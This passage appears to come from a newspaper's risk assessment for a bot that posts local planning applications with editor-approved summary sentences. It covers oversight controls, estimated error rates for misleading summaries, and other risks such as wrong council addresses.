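| Log | Application, instructions, sentence and approver's name, in a file the bot can't alter | A little storage |
| Owner | The newspaper's name and the editor's address on the profile and in the fixed reply | Nothing it should want to keep |
| Off switch | The editor or a deputy can cancel the posting key | A day's posts if someone does so by mistake |

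If nobody is available to approve the sentences, the bot posts the template without them. Readers still get the address and the deadline, so an editor on holiday has no reason to approve a batch without reading it.

The remaining risk lies mostly in sentences that are wrong but plausible. The model might write that a developer wants to demolish a pub when the application covers only the shed behind it. The filter would pass that sentence because it contains no name and no false number. At eight applications a day and 250 working days a year, the bot writes 2,000 sentences a year. If one in 200 is misleading and the editor catches four out of five of those, two will appear each year. Both rates are guesses. The paper should run the bot privately for a month to count how many sentences are misleading, though a month would produce only about 160 sentences, too few to measure such a rare fault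 precisely.

Other risks don't depend on the model. The council may publish a wrong address, and an accurate post may bring angry neighbours to an applicant's door. The paper can post a correction under a wrong post and keep both visible, but it can't undo a visit from the neighbours. If the trial shows that residents manage well enough with the council's own wording, the paper can drop the model's sentence and lose very little.
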